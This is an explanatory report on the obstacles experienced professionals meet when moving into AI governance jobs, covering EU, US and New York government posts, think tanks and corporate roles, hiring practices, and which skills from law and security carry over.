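# Moving into AI governance in mid-career or later: obstacles and programmes

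## AI governance jobs and the demand for experienced people

AI governance is the work of making, applying and checking the rules for how people build and use artificial intelligence. Governments, companies, think tanks and campaign groups employ people to do this work, in jobs as different as investigating an AI developer for breaking a statute, writing a paper on chip exports for legislators, and keeping a company's register of the AI systems it runs. A growing number of people try to move into these jobs after ten or twenty years in law, security, the civil service or industry. Employers say they want such people, but many still fail to make the move, for reasons that vary considerably between employers.

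### Three labour markets

In the summer of 2026 the European AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the EU's AI Act, advertised for a legal officer in Brussels. According to the vacancy notice, the European Commission's *Make a difference* (2026), the officer checks whether companies comply with the Act, helps to investigate possible infringements in a team with other specialists, advises on procedure, deals with member states and companies, and contributes to guidelines and codes of practice. The office can demand documents from AI developers, order corrective action and impose fines. Most of this would be familiar to a lawyer from a competition or product-safety authority, and the notice is aimed at such lawyers. Applicants need a law degree and two or three years in EU digital, competition or product-safety law, with hands-on experience of audits, investigations or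 compliance checks, and must also know the legal problems that AI raises.

The European Commission expects to fill about 40 contract posts in its AI Office during 2027, if the budget allows, for technologists, lawyers, operations staff and paralegals (*Job opportunities within the AI Office*, 2026). Applicants must be EU citizens with a thorough knowledge of one official EU language and a satisfactory knowledge of a second, and they must pass a computer-based multiple-choice test before the Commission can recruit them. They enter their details in a database, and recruiters pick the best matches as vacancies arise. Neither an invitation to the test nor an interview guarantees an offer. The first contract runs for one year, with extensions up to six. Long experience can raise the starting grade, but experienced applicants must still pass the test.

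Most US federal jobs require citizenship and living in or near Washington, according to *AI policy in the US government*, a guide by 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice and runs a job board. Some require a security clearance, which can take many months. Many are so partisan that a past donation to one party can rule a person out of roles under the other. The guide generally advises against starting in a low-level civil service job because promotion takes so long, but it makes an exception for people with substantial relevant experience from outside.

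State governments set different requirements again. New York's RAISE Act imposes transparency and reporting duties on developers of the most advanced AI models, and in August 2026 the state advertised two assistant directorships to carry it out, each paying $127,507 to $160,911 a year. The New York State Department of Financial Services' *Assistant Director for Policy, Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety & Education (RAISE)* (2026) requires ten years of relevant work, including three in roles involving AI, though a law degree may replace six years of specialised experience. The department's *Assistant Director for Operations, Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety & Education (RAISE)* (2026) asks for three years in roles involving technology instead. An experienced manager of public IT projects who has studied AI systems but never held an AI job could therefore meet the operations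 requirement but not the policy one. The department does not sponsor visas for either post. Formal eligibility is thus a good part of the difficulty in getting government jobs, and studying AI does not help candidates who need a visa to meet it.

Think tanks, advocacy groups and AI safety organisations also hire people for AI governance work. AI safety organisations are mostly non-profit groups, funders and research teams concerned with severe risks from advanced AI. Many have roots in academia and in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), one of the better-known employers, sought a research fellow in the summer of 2026 for London or Washington. The listing on Effective Altruism's *Opportunities Board* describes independent research meant to inform policy and industry, at £84,000 to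 £103,500 in Britain or $134,500 to $170,000 in the United States. A researcher of this kind picks a question, such as which tests a developer should run before releasing a model, works out what a government could feasibly require, and writes up the answer for busy readers. 80,000 Hours' *AI policy and strategy research* calls earlier research experience the most important qualification, and reports a warning from several experts that much of this research may prove useless. Advocacy groups press legislators to adopt policy proposals.

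No law sets out who may hold AI governance jobs, and hiring depends heavily on personal connections. *AI safety is maturing*, a 2026 article about operations and management jobs in the field, drew on eight accounts from the employers' side. According to four of them, a personal connection was the most common route to a hire, and three of the other four implied the same. A candidate who meets every advertised requirement can still be at a disadvantage if nobody inside can vouch for them.

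Corporate AI governance is compliance, risk and policy work inside companies that build or use AI. The Thai telecommunications company True advertised for an *Expert, Responsible AI* (2026) to write its internal AI policies, sort uses of AI by risk, set the approvals that a new system must pass, maintain the inventory of systems, and liaise between the technical, legal, risk and business teams. The bank BMO's *Senior Manager, Responsible AI Governance* reviews AI systems, assesses their risks and proposes controls, but manages no staff. The advertisement states that experience in responsible AI governance "is a MUST", which is a demanding requirement in such a new occupation. Someone who has run privacy compliance for fifteen years may do nearly the same work and still not meet it. However, some people move into these roles without changing employer, and the IAPP, the privacy profession's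 association, discusses them at length in tracking how companies staff the roles.

### Who the entrants are

"Mid-career" has no agreed meaning. 80,000 Hours' *Understanding trends in our AI job postings* (2025) counts one to four years of experience as junior and five to nine as mid-career, which leaves ten or more for senior. Successif, a career-advice organisation for experienced professionals, sets its threshold at five years. On the 80,000 Hours scale, the legal officer's post in Brussels is open to juniors, while the New York posts are for senior people. An established record in another occupation matters more than the number of years, because the entrant hopes to carry that record over and the employer has to judge it.

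The most detailed account of these people is *New talent is coming to AI safety*, a follow-up to *AI safety is maturing* by the same writers. They interviewed 18 experienced professionals trying to enter AI safety and seven people involved in hiring or talent-matching. The professionals had 15 years of experience on average, some more than 30, in technology, policy, law, consulting, government, healthcare, communications, operations and education. At least three had left stable, well-paid jobs while supporting families. The professionals' motives included fear of catastrophe, a wish to use their knowledge of institutions, and parenthood. Several interviewees also pointed to recent upheaval in government, non-profit and technology employment, which has put experienced people on the job market. Most of the sample came forward after reading the earlier article on hiring problems, so the sample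 probably contains more frustrated applicants than a random one would.

Career advisers are also steering experienced people towards AI work. In July 2026 80,000 Hours stopped listing mid-career and senior jobs in global health, animal welfare and climate change, on the ground that experienced people would do far more good working on advanced AI. It kept junior jobs in those areas as places to build skills that might later be useful in AI work (*Why we're increasing the AI focus of our job board*, 2026). The change reflects the advisers' view of where experience is needed, but does not create any jobs.

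### How strong is the demand?

Most of the data cover AI safety as a whole. Technical research is the largest part of that field and governance a smaller one, so findings about the field may not hold for governance. Żurek reviewed about three years of published material for *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026) and found surprisingly little current information on what governance organisations need.

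The most concrete figures come from AIS Hiring Snapshot's *The entry-level cliff in AI safety hiring* (2026), which collected 69 open roles directly from the recruitment systems of eight organisations on 17 June 2026. Of these, 46% (about 32) had an explicitly senior title, and 6% (about four) were open to people early in their careers. A program classified titles as senior if they contained keywords such as "director", "principal", "head", "manager", "lead" or "founding", and left titles with no such word unclassified. A role counted as open to early-career applicants if its title contained a word like "junior" or "fellow", or if the description asked for two years' experience or less.

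The snapshot relies mostly on keywords to judge seniority, because only 11 of the 69 advertisements named a minimum number of years of experience. The median among those 11 was four years, which 80,000 Hours would class as junior. The snapshot is therefore good evidence that beginners find few openings, but weaker evidence that employers want people with fifteen years of experience. Its companion page, *Method & limitations* (2026), cautions against treating advertisements as a measure of need, since organisations often fill senior posts without advertising them.

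The sample is even smaller for governance. The *Coverage roster* (2026) shows that Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models, supplied 24 of the roles, and that three research organisations together supplied 51. The UK government's AI institute supplied six. The count did not yet include GovAI, the only employer on the roster labelled "governance".

The 80,000 Hours job board showed a rather different picture a year earlier. Its AI-related listings rose from an average of 63 a month in 2023 to 105 in 2024, but most were for junior and mid-career roles, and few were senior. Some of the difference comes from definitions, since one count is based on job titles and the other on experience bands. The board's editors also choose which jobs to list. But 80,000 Hours reported often hearing from employers who would love to hire people with many years or decades of experience,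 and thought such jobs might seldom be advertised. If so, public listings understate the demand for senior people, and people from outside the field are the least likely to hear of the openings.

In late 2025 MATS Research, which runs a fellowship for AI safety researchers, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders. They argued for hiring senior people because each senior researcher can supervise only a few juniors before quality suffers. Organisations short of supervisors therefore look for people who can work almost alone, which excludes most newcomers. This argument applies to seniority in AI safety research, not in other fields such as law. In governance, the interviewees described a shortage of people with direct experience of how government works, including which agencies exist, how a legislature differs from a ministry, and when a proposal has a chance. Former civil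 servants have this experience. However, MATS conducted fewer interviews on governance than on technical work, so this finding, though more encouraging for outsiders, is less certain.

BlueDot Impact's *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs* provides similar evidence. BlueDot, which teaches courses on AI risk, describes the policy lead these employers hope for as someone who has worked directly with government, has a network there and can turn technical research into usable briefings. Since few people have five years in AI safety, employers told BlueDot they would accept a strong record on similar projects elsewhere, provided the person cared about the risks. They would also accept a few impressive projects in place of long service. BlueDot concludes that capable outsiders mainly lack knowledge of the field. This diagnosis deserves some caution because BlueDot recommends its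 own free course as the remedy.

People disagree about how much experience is enough. 80,000 Hours' *Survey results* (2025) reports answers from 38 leaders of organisations working on advanced AI. They named people with policy experience among the hardest to find, but the report concludes that one to three years of it is plenty. The shortage therefore doesn't guarantee a job for someone with twenty years of policy experience.

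The broadest claim about demand comes from the 2026 Summit on Existential Security, a small invitation-only meeting of people who work on extreme risks. In memos written for the meeting, attendees broadly agreed that AI safety is now limited by talent rather than funding. A survey held beforehand, in February, asked which sub-fields most needed significantly more resources, but did not ask respondents to choose between talent and funding as the main limit. In the 59 published responses, advocacy, policy and governance came near the top, while technical safety research ranked tenth of fourteen. One respondent thought it much more important to attract experienced people who could found and lead organisations than to bring in more juniors. The organisers chose the guests, and critics objected that the guests largely shared one outlook. The findings therefore show what an influential group believes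 about the shortage, but do not measure the shortage itself.

### Hundreds of applicants and empty posts

Despite this demand and a large number of applicants, posts have stayed empty for months. Hiring managers in *New talent is coming to AI safety* described hundreds of applications for single roles, including 670 for one special-projects position. The organisations believe they have very little time, yet some openly preferred a vacancy to the risk of a wrong hire. Nobody has counted how many posts are empty, or for how long, so the evidence comes from the accounts of people who hire and people who apply.

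Low pay can explain why specialists turn down some jobs. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reported that the office in Brussels still lacked a head for its safety unit and a lead scientific adviser, although the deadline for the adviser's post had passed the previous December. Recent postings there offered between $55,000 and $120,000, lightly taxed, when technical staff at leading AI companies could earn seven figures. Low pay does not explain, however, why an organisation with 670 applicants finds nobody to hire.

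Not everyone agrees that there is a shortage. One leader interviewed for *AI safety is maturing* saw no serious gap, having just filled a difficult operations post through a referral. Nick (2026), in *80,000 Hours says we need more people*, inferred that the field already had the people it needed because each new listing seemed to draw hundreds of applicants with excellent credentials. But the number of applications is poor evidence either way. AI tools have made applying easy, and recruiters described candidates who could not discuss the experience listed on their own CVs. One organisation found that people with impressive operational records did surprisingly badly in work trials, while a candidate with a less obvious background excelled.

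Weak applications cannot be the whole explanation either, because another hiring manager routinely saw at least 20 people in a round who looked ready to advance at once. An employer with that many candidates may still lack a reliable way to tell which of them can do the job, or enough senior staff to supervise the person it chooses.

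## How hiring processes screen out experienced outsiders

The fullest accounts of how AI safety organisations choose among experienced applicants are two interview studies from 2026, *AI safety is maturing* and its follow-up, *New talent is coming to AI safety*. Neither covers government departments or corporate AI governance, and neither separates governance jobs from other AI safety jobs. *AI safety is maturing* covers operations and management jobs. Its two writers approached about 20 organisations, heard back from twelve, and published after seven interviews and one written reply, mostly from groups that work on governance or that train and recruit people for the field. One person gave two of the interviews, so the interviews and written reply come from at most seven people.

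For the follow-up, the writers sorted interviews with 18 professionals and seven people from the hiring side into themes. They did not distinguish professionals who had already found work in the field from those still looking. Both writers were also trying to enter the field at their own expense, and they warned that this made them quick to see a problem. The number of interviewees who raised a complaint is therefore poor evidence of how common it is. But the interviewees gave detailed accounts that together cover every stage of the process. Thirteen people called entering AI safety the most complicated career change they had ever made.

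### Jobs that never reach an advertisement

Many experienced outsiders never get the chance to apply for a job because it isn't advertised. The field-building blogger gergo (2025), in *Why experienced professionals fail to land high-impact roles (FBB #5)*, would not be surprised if 30–50% of paid roles in AI safety and effective altruism went to people who never answered an advertisement. Some are referred, while others volunteer until the organisation starts paying them, pick up a small contract after meeting someone at a conference, or raise money for their own project. Conor Barnes, replying to gergo, put the unadvertised share at over 80% for senior hires and about 20% for junior ones. Both estimates are impressions, since nobody has counted. If they are roughly right, a former head of department can see a much smaller share of the market than a new graduate can.

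Employers have practical reasons for relying on referrals. *Experience of a 'generalist' transitioning into AI safety in 2026* (Marais, 2026) described six months of volunteering, courses and networking that produced promising leads but no paid contract. Ben West, who hires for non-research roles, replied that it was hard to word an advertisement so that only very capable people answered it. The title "senior" puts off talented younger people. Asking for people who have done the same job before shrinks the pool, and asking for "highly skilled" people mostly tests their self-confidence. West could instead ask trusted contacts for names, which worked well but "means I don't hire from outside my circle".

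Some organisations advise their own staff to look for candidates rather than wait for applications. SaferAI's *Building a high talent density organization* argues that the best candidates probably won't apply, so the organisation should search its employees' networks and ask the field's training programmes for help. Such a search can include outsiders, since an employee who once worked in a ministry could name former colleagues there. But the organisations in *AI safety is maturing* mostly searched within the field. They hired research managers from past fellowship cohorts or moved researchers into management, which some accepted out of a sense of duty. One participant described having to correct the work of operations teams whose members had no background in operations.

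### Unfamiliar job titles

Outsiders who do find an advertisement may not recognise the job. Four interviewees in the follow-up study said employers used terms with no standard equivalent elsewhere, which made listings hard for specialists to find or interpret. Five described listings that seemed to combine all of an employer's unmet needs into one job. A few said the field did not yet treat some occupations, including product management and strategic communications, as distinct.

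Mark Aiken, who has worked in recruitment and human resources, gave an example of a vague job title in the discussion of Marais's account. A growing organisation that advertises for an "HR manager" will attract people who have run recruitment and written staff policies. If it needs someone to set pay and handle employment rules in several countries, it should advertise for a specialist in those subjects, so that people with Aiken's background know not to apply. "Chief of staff" is even more confusing, because the job is strategic in some organisations and close to an administrative assistant's in others. Vague titles waste insiders' time too, but insiders can more easily ask a friend what the employer has in mind.

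### The first sift

Reviewers can give each application very little attention. One interviewee put the time spent on a CV at 30 seconds, while the other estimate in the follow-up study was five minutes. One organisation received 670 applications for a single post, which would take one reviewer about six hours to read at 30 seconds each, or 56 hours at five minutes each. In 30 seconds, a reviewer can spot a familiar employer or fellowship but can hardly work out what a deputy director in a transport ministry did.

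In gergo's view, newcomers at this stage usually lack "context", meaning knowledge of the field's priorities, organisations, debates and vocabulary. The blog post lists dozens of things a candidate might know, including terms such as "s-risk" (a risk of suffering on a vast scale) and "p(doom)" (a person's estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe), books, the field's leading thinkers and best-known opponents, and the collapse of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder had been a major donor. One highly skilled newcomer applied to be chief of staff at Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker since renamed Coefficient Giving, and was rejected in the first round without understanding why. The same person told gergo "Oh, I get it now" after going to an effective altruism conference.

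People on the hiring side described much the same thing. Five interviewees reported questions about candidates' values that in practice tested familiarity with the community, such as which events candidates had attended, which programmes they had completed and whether they used the right words. Three organisations had difficulty reading credentials from elsewhere, and nine candidates did not know which signals mattered. One person who matches candidates with employers had been asked to screen for taste, judgement and a unique online presence, but there was no shared definition of these qualities. Some professionals resorted to experimenting, including one who framed the same career differently depending on whether an employer seemed to put shared values or competence first.

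*AI safety is maturing* reports that employers differ on what to put first when hiring. Some choose commitment to the mission, because they think a committed person can pick up the context later. Others choose professional competence, and think that anyone willing to apply at the field's salaries has already shown some commitment. The same application can therefore do well with one organisation and fail at once with another. The paper also suggests that hiring managers may mistake a candidate who doesn't know the vocabulary for one who doesn't care about the problem.

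Prejudice about other occupations adds to the difficulty. A public health specialist with more than twenty years' experience, mostly in US federal, state and local government, wrote in response to the follow-up study that several people in AI safety had called former government employees a poor fit because they were too rigid and rule-bound. The specialist replied that public health staff constantly make decisions about new problems with too little information and money, and that employers who ask for start-up experience overlook people who learned the same skills elsewhere. The remarks came up in general conversations and about particular projects, never about an advertised post, so they do not show that anyone lost a job because of this prejudice. Yet employers had told MATS a few months earlier that there was a shortage of people who know how government works.

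The number of qualified applicants depends on what the employer counts as a qualification. *AI safety's biggest talent gap isn't researchers*, by Kairos and Constellation, two organisations that run AI safety talent programmes, reports that research posts often attract dozens of qualified applicants. Non-research posts often attract hundreds of applicants, but only zero to five meet the core requirements of strong commitment to the mission, meaningful knowledge of AI safety and general competence. Long service in another occupation does not supply the first two, and these posts needed more knowledge of the field than an introductory course gives. Many of the applicants who fell short could therefore be capable people who are new to the subject. Lateral Workshop, a short programme for experienced professionals, describes its intended participants in the same way.

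*Why it's so hard to get experienced senior managers for EA* complains that organisations announce a shortage of senior managers and then look only within the effective altruism movement, where such people are rare. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* reports that employers hiring senior operations staff mostly have to choose between junior candidates who share their aims and senior ones who don't.

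How much context an applicant needs depends on the job. Kairos and Constellation think an experienced professional with no AI safety background can usually do "hard ops", such as finance, law and human resources. They think "soft ops", such as programme management, requires enough understanding of the field to spot opportunities an outsider would miss. Within governance, gergo expects context to matter less in narrow subjects such as compute governance, which deals with controls on the chips used to train AI, than in broad policy strategy and management. On this view, a lawyer has a reasonable chance of being hired to draft contracts, but would also need a good deal of context to be hired to run a policy team.

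People disagree about how long the missing knowledge takes to acquire. Several participants in *AI safety is maturing* thought a competent senior professional could reach a working level in weeks, whereas professional judgement takes years. One organisation reported that a senior person with no AI safety experience, hired to deal with outside institutions, learned enough within weeks and greatly improved the organisation's efficiency. This single case shows that fast learning is possible, but not how often it happens. A reader who had run a small AI safety group in Australia and New Zealand doubted that weeks would be enough without extensive individual mentoring, which few organisations offer. The reader added that a newcomer can reduce the field's competing views to a few bullet points and wrongly believe they have understood them.

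### Work tests and trials

A work test is a sample task that an applicant completes during hiring. It should favour experienced outsiders, because they can show what they can do without first explaining where they learned it. *AI safety is maturing* reports that employers relied on work tests for operations jobs, though they disagreed about almost everything else. Such tests can cover more than routine tasks. *Some surprising hiring practices I follow*, by a hiring manager with more than ten years in effective altruism organisations, describes a roughly two-hour test for career advisers at 80,000 Hours. Candidates spend most of it on a call with a staff member, discussing people the organisation might advise.

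Hiring tests can screen out experienced outsiders by being too long or measuring the wrong thing. A senior professional in the follow-up study went through eight stages over eight months for a job managing a small team. The process included two work tests totalling eight hours, several interviews with the leadership and a work trial, which was more than this person would have expected for a more senior job in another industry. Another interviewee pointed out that on-site trials lasting several days are hard for people who live far from the few cities where these organisations work, need a visa or cannot leave their current job. In one case, the test focused on a different skill from the one in the job description, so a well-suited candidate could fail it.

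Five interviewees also said that a good application often takes much longer than the employer's estimate, and one had seen forms with a half-hour estimate that contained several essay questions. The writers calculated that if 500 people each spend four hours on an application, they spend 2,000 hours in total, about a year of full-time work, and 1,996 of those hours are spent by people who don't get the job. Even if 90% of the applications are careless AI-written ones that took almost no effort, the 50 serious applicants still spend 200 hours, or five working weeks, on one vacancy, and later stages add to that total.

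Long hiring processes burden insiders too. A recruiter at an effective altruism organisation reported applying to 16 organisations and spending more than 100 hours on the search, after four part-time jobs in the movement and two years on the board of one of its organisations. Long processes therefore don't prove that employers are hostile to outsiders. But newcomers lack the recruiter's knowledge of how these employers work, so they spend the same hours without knowing which applications are worth the time.

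Each extra stage also adds a chance of rejecting a suitable candidate. If each of eight stages wrongly rejected 10% of suitable candidates, and the errors were independent, only 43% would reach the end (0.9 to the power of eight). If each stage rejected 20%, only 17% would. Real stages are not independent and nobody knows their error rates, but adding a stage to catch bad candidates can also lose many good ones. The post *Hiring* suggests that many effective altruism organisations reject too many good candidates in this way, even though it rates their assessment as better than the average employer's. An organisation that prefers people who know the movement starts with a tiny pool, and by its own account the best candidate may be worth far more than a typical one, so it has more reason than a bank to worry about rejecting good candidates.

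### Interviews and references

Experienced candidates may meet interviewers who know less about the job than they do. Eight accounts in the follow-up study describe interviewers who were still learning how to assess skills such as operations or communications. Some relied heavily on questions written by AI, and some were early in their own careers. One candidate reached the last interview after weeks of forms and tests and found that the interviewer did not know their earlier work. Another, with about fifteen years in senior digital product roles, met organisations that could not think of any use for those skills.

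The interview format also matters. *Some surprising hiring practices I follow* defends unstructured interviews, in which questions depend on the candidate's answers, because they let an interviewer probe a doubt or follow up a strength. That could help someone with an unusual career. But another experienced recruiter replied that interviewers find structured interviews dull and can easily favour the more pleasant option, and that nearly all of their own best hires had come from a carefully designed process. Several readers favoured fixed topics with free follow-up questions. This compromise is probably better for outsiders, because every candidate has to show the same skills and the interviewer can still ask what a line on the CV means.

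gergo expects that hiring managers for senior posts will often prefer a less experienced insider to an older newcomer, because they assume older people are harder to persuade and don't want to risk arguing about which AI risks matter most. Geoffrey Miller replied that prejudice against older people was common in effective altruism, and that organisations also look for left-leaning politics under the name of shared values. Patrick Gruban, who had just turned 50, had not experienced this prejudice and found people receptive, though he had needed to learn how younger colleagues communicate. No published figures compare applicants' success by age. Interviewers can easily test whether a candidate is open to changing their mind by disagreeing with them, instead of making assumptions based on age.

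References favour insiders. In *Some surprising hiring practices I follow*, a hiring manager finds references most useful when they come from someone who has worked with both the candidate and the manager, because the manager then knows how generous that person usually is. Few outsiders can offer such a referee. Many large companies and local governments will confirm only a former employee's job title and dates, so someone who has done good work in a council for twenty years may get a reference with no information about the quality of that work. Some employers also collect informal references without telling the candidate. One recruiter, who had been asked about their own current subordinates, now usually refuses such requests unless the candidate agrees. These requests are riskier for a mid-career applicant whose employer doesn't know about the job search than for a student.

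### What rejected candidates do next

Seven interviewees in the follow-up study said the lack of feedback was a major problem. Rejected candidates often cannot tell whether they lacked a skill, described it badly, applied at the wrong time or lost to someone slightly better. One person with ten years in product work was told to show initiative by building something, but nobody could say what to build or whom it would impress. Candidates also hold back their own feedback; one did not criticise an organisation's hiring because that organisation was also their reference.

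Employers can give rejected applicants useful feedback without spending much time on it. In the discussion of Roman, in *A complete overview of our AI safety talent pipelines*, a mid-career grantmaker described being rejected by "CG", evidently Coefficient Giving, for having no visible background in the field. The letter contained detailed, friendly comments but no advice on where to learn more. A former classmate who worked there sent links to advice and courses, and the grantmaker doubted they would have taken any further steps without them. Another reader had seen such links in some organisations' first-round rejection letters. At least one employer has tried sending the same general feedback to everyone rejected at a given stage, which avoids writing hundreds of separate letters.

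People who get no feedback eventually stop trying. Seven of the professionals came to feel that they could not keep up the effort. Former participants in programmes for career changers said that a meaningful number of their fellow participants, including people with deep experience in technology and finance, had concluded the field was closed to them. One spoke of "gates and keys and locks that you don't understand". The leaders of these programmes had sometimes advised people to look elsewhere. That may have been sound advice for some of them, and the study has no measure of how well any of the seven would have done in a job.

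Five professionals turned to their own ventures or projects instead, and three more were considering it. Some registered organisations, opened consultancies or sold services, while others stopped applying and worked on independent projects. One interviewee worried that this would scatter people across many small efforts when promising existing projects needed help to grow, but also thought that trying many things in parallel might be the best strategy, since nobody knows what will make AI go well. Either way, employers lose people with experience of running things, whom they had said they were short of.

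### How far employers' caution is justified

Employers have good reason to fear a bad senior hire. A large company or a council can absorb one mediocre employee, but the same mistake may decide whether an organisation of a dozen people succeeds. A poor policy director could damage relations with legislators that took years to build. gergo adds that funders may see a dismissal as a sign of bad management. Small organisations also have limited time to train people, and little reason to risk hiring an outsider when other good applicants can contribute almost at once. *Experiences and learnings from both sides of the AI safety job market*, an older account by a recruiter at Apollo Research, which tests AI models, reported that the field had enough such applicants, whereas other industries expect to spend months on training.

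This risk is a good reason to test finalists seriously and to question people who have worked with them in depth, but a much weaker reason to leave a post empty. Leaving a full-time job vacant for three months loses about 500 hours of work, while spending five minutes instead of 30 seconds on each of 670 applications adds about 50 hours. Seven professionals in the follow-up study noticed that the field takes bold risks with grants but very few with staff. A recruiter from regulated financial services, commenting on the same study, said that employers there treat some failed hires as a normal cost and control that cost through consistent selection and good performance management.

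A short contract also limits the damage if a hire doesn't work out. One of gergo's readers connects lobbyists with 20 to 40 years' experience to organisations that need help on a policy project. If the match works, the organisation can keep the lobbyist on, and otherwise both move on without ill feeling. This works better for self-employed people than for a civil servant who would have to resign first.

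The large number of AI-written applications also makes screening harder. Recruiters have seen CVs tailored so closely to the advertisement that they could not be true, and a polished essay no longer shows that its writer can think. This is a reason to replace essays with a short live task or a telephone call. It does not make conference attendance a better guide to ability, and the field's vocabulary is no harder to fake than a CV. At the organisation where people with impressive operational records did badly in work trials, the best performer came from a less obvious background, which supports giving more people a short test before a reviewer rejects unfamiliar candidates.

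Shared priorities are the hardest reason to assess, because in some jobs they are part of the work. A policy lead has to decide which bill to support and which compromise to accept, often without instructions, and someone who thinks catastrophic risk from AI is a fantasy will decide differently from the rest of the team. The reader from Australia and New Zealand added that an organisation that hires a specialist with little grasp of strategy may never be able to promote that person, and that other employers may later treat the hire as an endorsement. A community organiser in Sydney defended early rejection on grounds of culture, arguing that it saves both sides time and that detailed feedback would only teach unsuitable candidates to hide the mismatch. The organiser also thought that managers who had tried senior outsiders and regretted it deserved a hearing. That is fair, but a manager who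 stops after one or two bad experiences will never find out whether they were typical.

However, employers can ask candidates about their priorities directly. David Kristoffersson, a hiring manager at a small AI safety and governance group, told gergo that candidates there must take AI risk seriously and have thought about it, but don't need to know the in-group language, people or events. For example, they should understand that AI might develop very fast, but needn't have heard the phrase "takeoff speed". Kristoffersson had set out to hire more widely while keeping the organisation's purpose, and warned that other employers might not share this approach. Such questions test the quality employers say they need. Event attendance mostly shows who lives near the events and has free weekends, and for a payroll or contracts job, even a sincere answer about AI timelines predicts little about how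 well someone will do it.

None of these judgements rests on good data about who succeeds, because employers rarely see the work of the people they reject. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* notes that even the best assessment methods predict job performance only moderately well. A reader of *Some surprising hiring practices I follow* suggested letting a small random share of rejected candidates through to the next round to see how many do well there. Another participant in the discussion tracks what rejected applicants achieve at similar organisations and finds this reasonably informative, although it misses everyone who leaves the field. MATS has begun to check its own selection. For its summer 2026 fellowship, most of the applicants who advanced did so on a combined score, but three special routes let through some who had fallen short of it. MATS's *Did the special-advance pathways add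 value?* compares how the two groups performed. Because the fellows are researchers, a think tank can learn little from the comparison about lawyers or civil servants, but it could run the same check on its own applicants.

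## Which skills carry over from law, security, government and industry

Żurek's review of talent constraints is the widest survey of what AI safety employers want. In late April 2026 she collected every post and document she could find, leaving out some that seemed repetitive, unreliable or out of date. She also drew on five unpublished interviews with senior operations professionals and on conversations with several people who work in the field. A companion post, *Hiring landscape in AI safety*, links to the full collection. Żurek had been around AI safety for only four months, and she warned that much of the material came from a few people and organisations that publish a lot, including MATS.

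For governance, Żurek drew up a list of useful skills and qualities from five posts:

- knowledge of a political system and its institutions, including how to get things through a bureaucracy
- the ability to build relationships across party lines and with people who disagree
- clear writing and speaking, especially about technical subjects for non-experts
- a sense of political timing, and the patience to accept partial wins
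- technical knowledge of AI combined with a background in policy
- deep knowledge of one subject, such as AI chips, information security or the Chinese AI industry
- careful reasoning from evidence, including statistics
- the ability to work independently under stress and to tight deadlines

Most jobs need only some of these skills. People can learn many of them in twenty years of ordinary professional work that has nothing to do with AI safety. The main exceptions are technical knowledge of AI and, for most people, expertise in a subject that matters to AI policy.

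Żurek is less certain about governance than about any other part of the field. The fullest public account she found of what governance employers want dated from 2023. Newer, unpublished data pointed to a need for experienced political operators and people who understand both technology and policy. She counted roughly 15 to 20 fellowships that prepare people for governance work within the community concerned with extreme AI risks, and guessed that the number of people finishing them each year is in the mid-hundreds. Most had plenty of applicants, but at least a few left places unfilled, perhaps because too few applicants met the basic requirements.

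The review does not match skills to occupations. Job advertisements are more useful for that because employers separate required experience from preferred experience. But the person they hire may not match the advertisement.

### Lawyers

Lawyers with competition or product-safety experience are the obvious candidates for the legal officer's post at the European Commission in Brussels. The Commission accepts applicants who have worked for a regulator and those who have advised or represented companies that regulators supervise, but even a senior lawyer would not qualify without regulatory experience. Experience in data protection, cybersecurity law or market surveillance (checks on products already on sale) is an advantage. Applicants must also know the AI Act, but someone who has spent years on EU digital law can learn it much as they learned earlier regulations.

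Research posts require more adjustment. The Institute for Law & AI's *(Senior) Research Scholar* advertisement, which closed in April 2026, offered an expert in EU law $100,000 to $175,000 for a year's work. The scholar does independent research on AI regulation and consults for organisations with a stake in European AI rules. Practising lawyers mostly tell clients what the law requires, whereas a researcher often has to judge what it should require, and whether a regulator could enforce it, before any legislature or court has settled the question.

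Jonathan Iwry is one of this year's fellows at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. According to IAPS's *2026 AI Policy Fellows*, he has worked at a global law firm and spent a summer as a research fellow at the Institute for Law & AI. He is now at the Wharton School of the University of Pennsylvania, where he studies how AI challenges legal ideas such as responsibility and control.

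Ciara O'Buachalla took a longer route into corporate AI governance. According to *How Ciara O'Buachalla Pivoted from Law to AI Governance*, an interview published by the law firm Pinsent Masons, she worked as a lawyer in private practice and in-house, then took an MBA, worked at Amazon and founded an AI start-up. She is now AI Governance Advisor at the computer accessories maker Logitech. O'Buachalla thinks lawyers suit this work because their training prepares them for ambiguity, change and complex regulation, yet she also names ambiguity as one of the hardest things about leaving legal practice. She may mean two different kinds of ambiguity. Lawyers get a lot of practice at interpreting unclear rules, but much less at working in a company where nobody has decided who is responsible for following them. O'Buachalla had years in business to get used to that, so her career doesn't show that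 a lawyer can go straight from a firm into such a job.

### Security specialists

Information security covers very different jobs, and the best-paid policy posts may suit only a few of the people who do them. For example, Anthropic's job advert *Senior Safeguards Policy Lead, Cyber Harms* (2026) offered $285,000 to $330,000 for someone in Washington to run its policy on who may use the most sensitive cyber capabilities of its Claude models. The job involves no coding. Applicants must have dealt directly with the US government on cybersecurity and written policy positions or formal reports for officials. They also need extensive experience in cybersecurity policy, including coordinated vulnerability disclosure, in which someone who finds a software flaw tells the maker privately and allows time to fix it before publishing it.

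Anthropic expects the person it hires to discuss technical safeguards in depth, but lists the ability to interpret vulnerability reports and technical evaluations only as a preferred qualification. A policy official from a cybersecurity agency could therefore meet every minimum requirement, while a penetration tester with fifteen years of experience could meet none.

Hands-on specialists fit better in an enforcement team. For its 2027 posts in the AI Office, the European Commission wants technology specialists who can, for example, assess how well a developer protects a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), attack a system to find its weaknesses, or audit it against legal requirements. Experience of regulatory supervision helps but isn't required, and the call sets no minimum number of years for this profile. Specialists from a company's security team would still have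 to present their findings differently, because a regulator needs to know which legal duty the developer may have broken and what evidence would prove it, as well as how to fix the weakness.

People who manage IT risk can find similar work inside a large institution. In May, the European Commission (2026) advertised for an IT service officer in AI governance, risk and compliance, based in its technology department. Żurek also sees a need for security expertise in regulatory agencies, and found very few programmes that train people in AI security. She was unsure how long the need would last, because AI models are getting so good at finding and exploiting software flaws.

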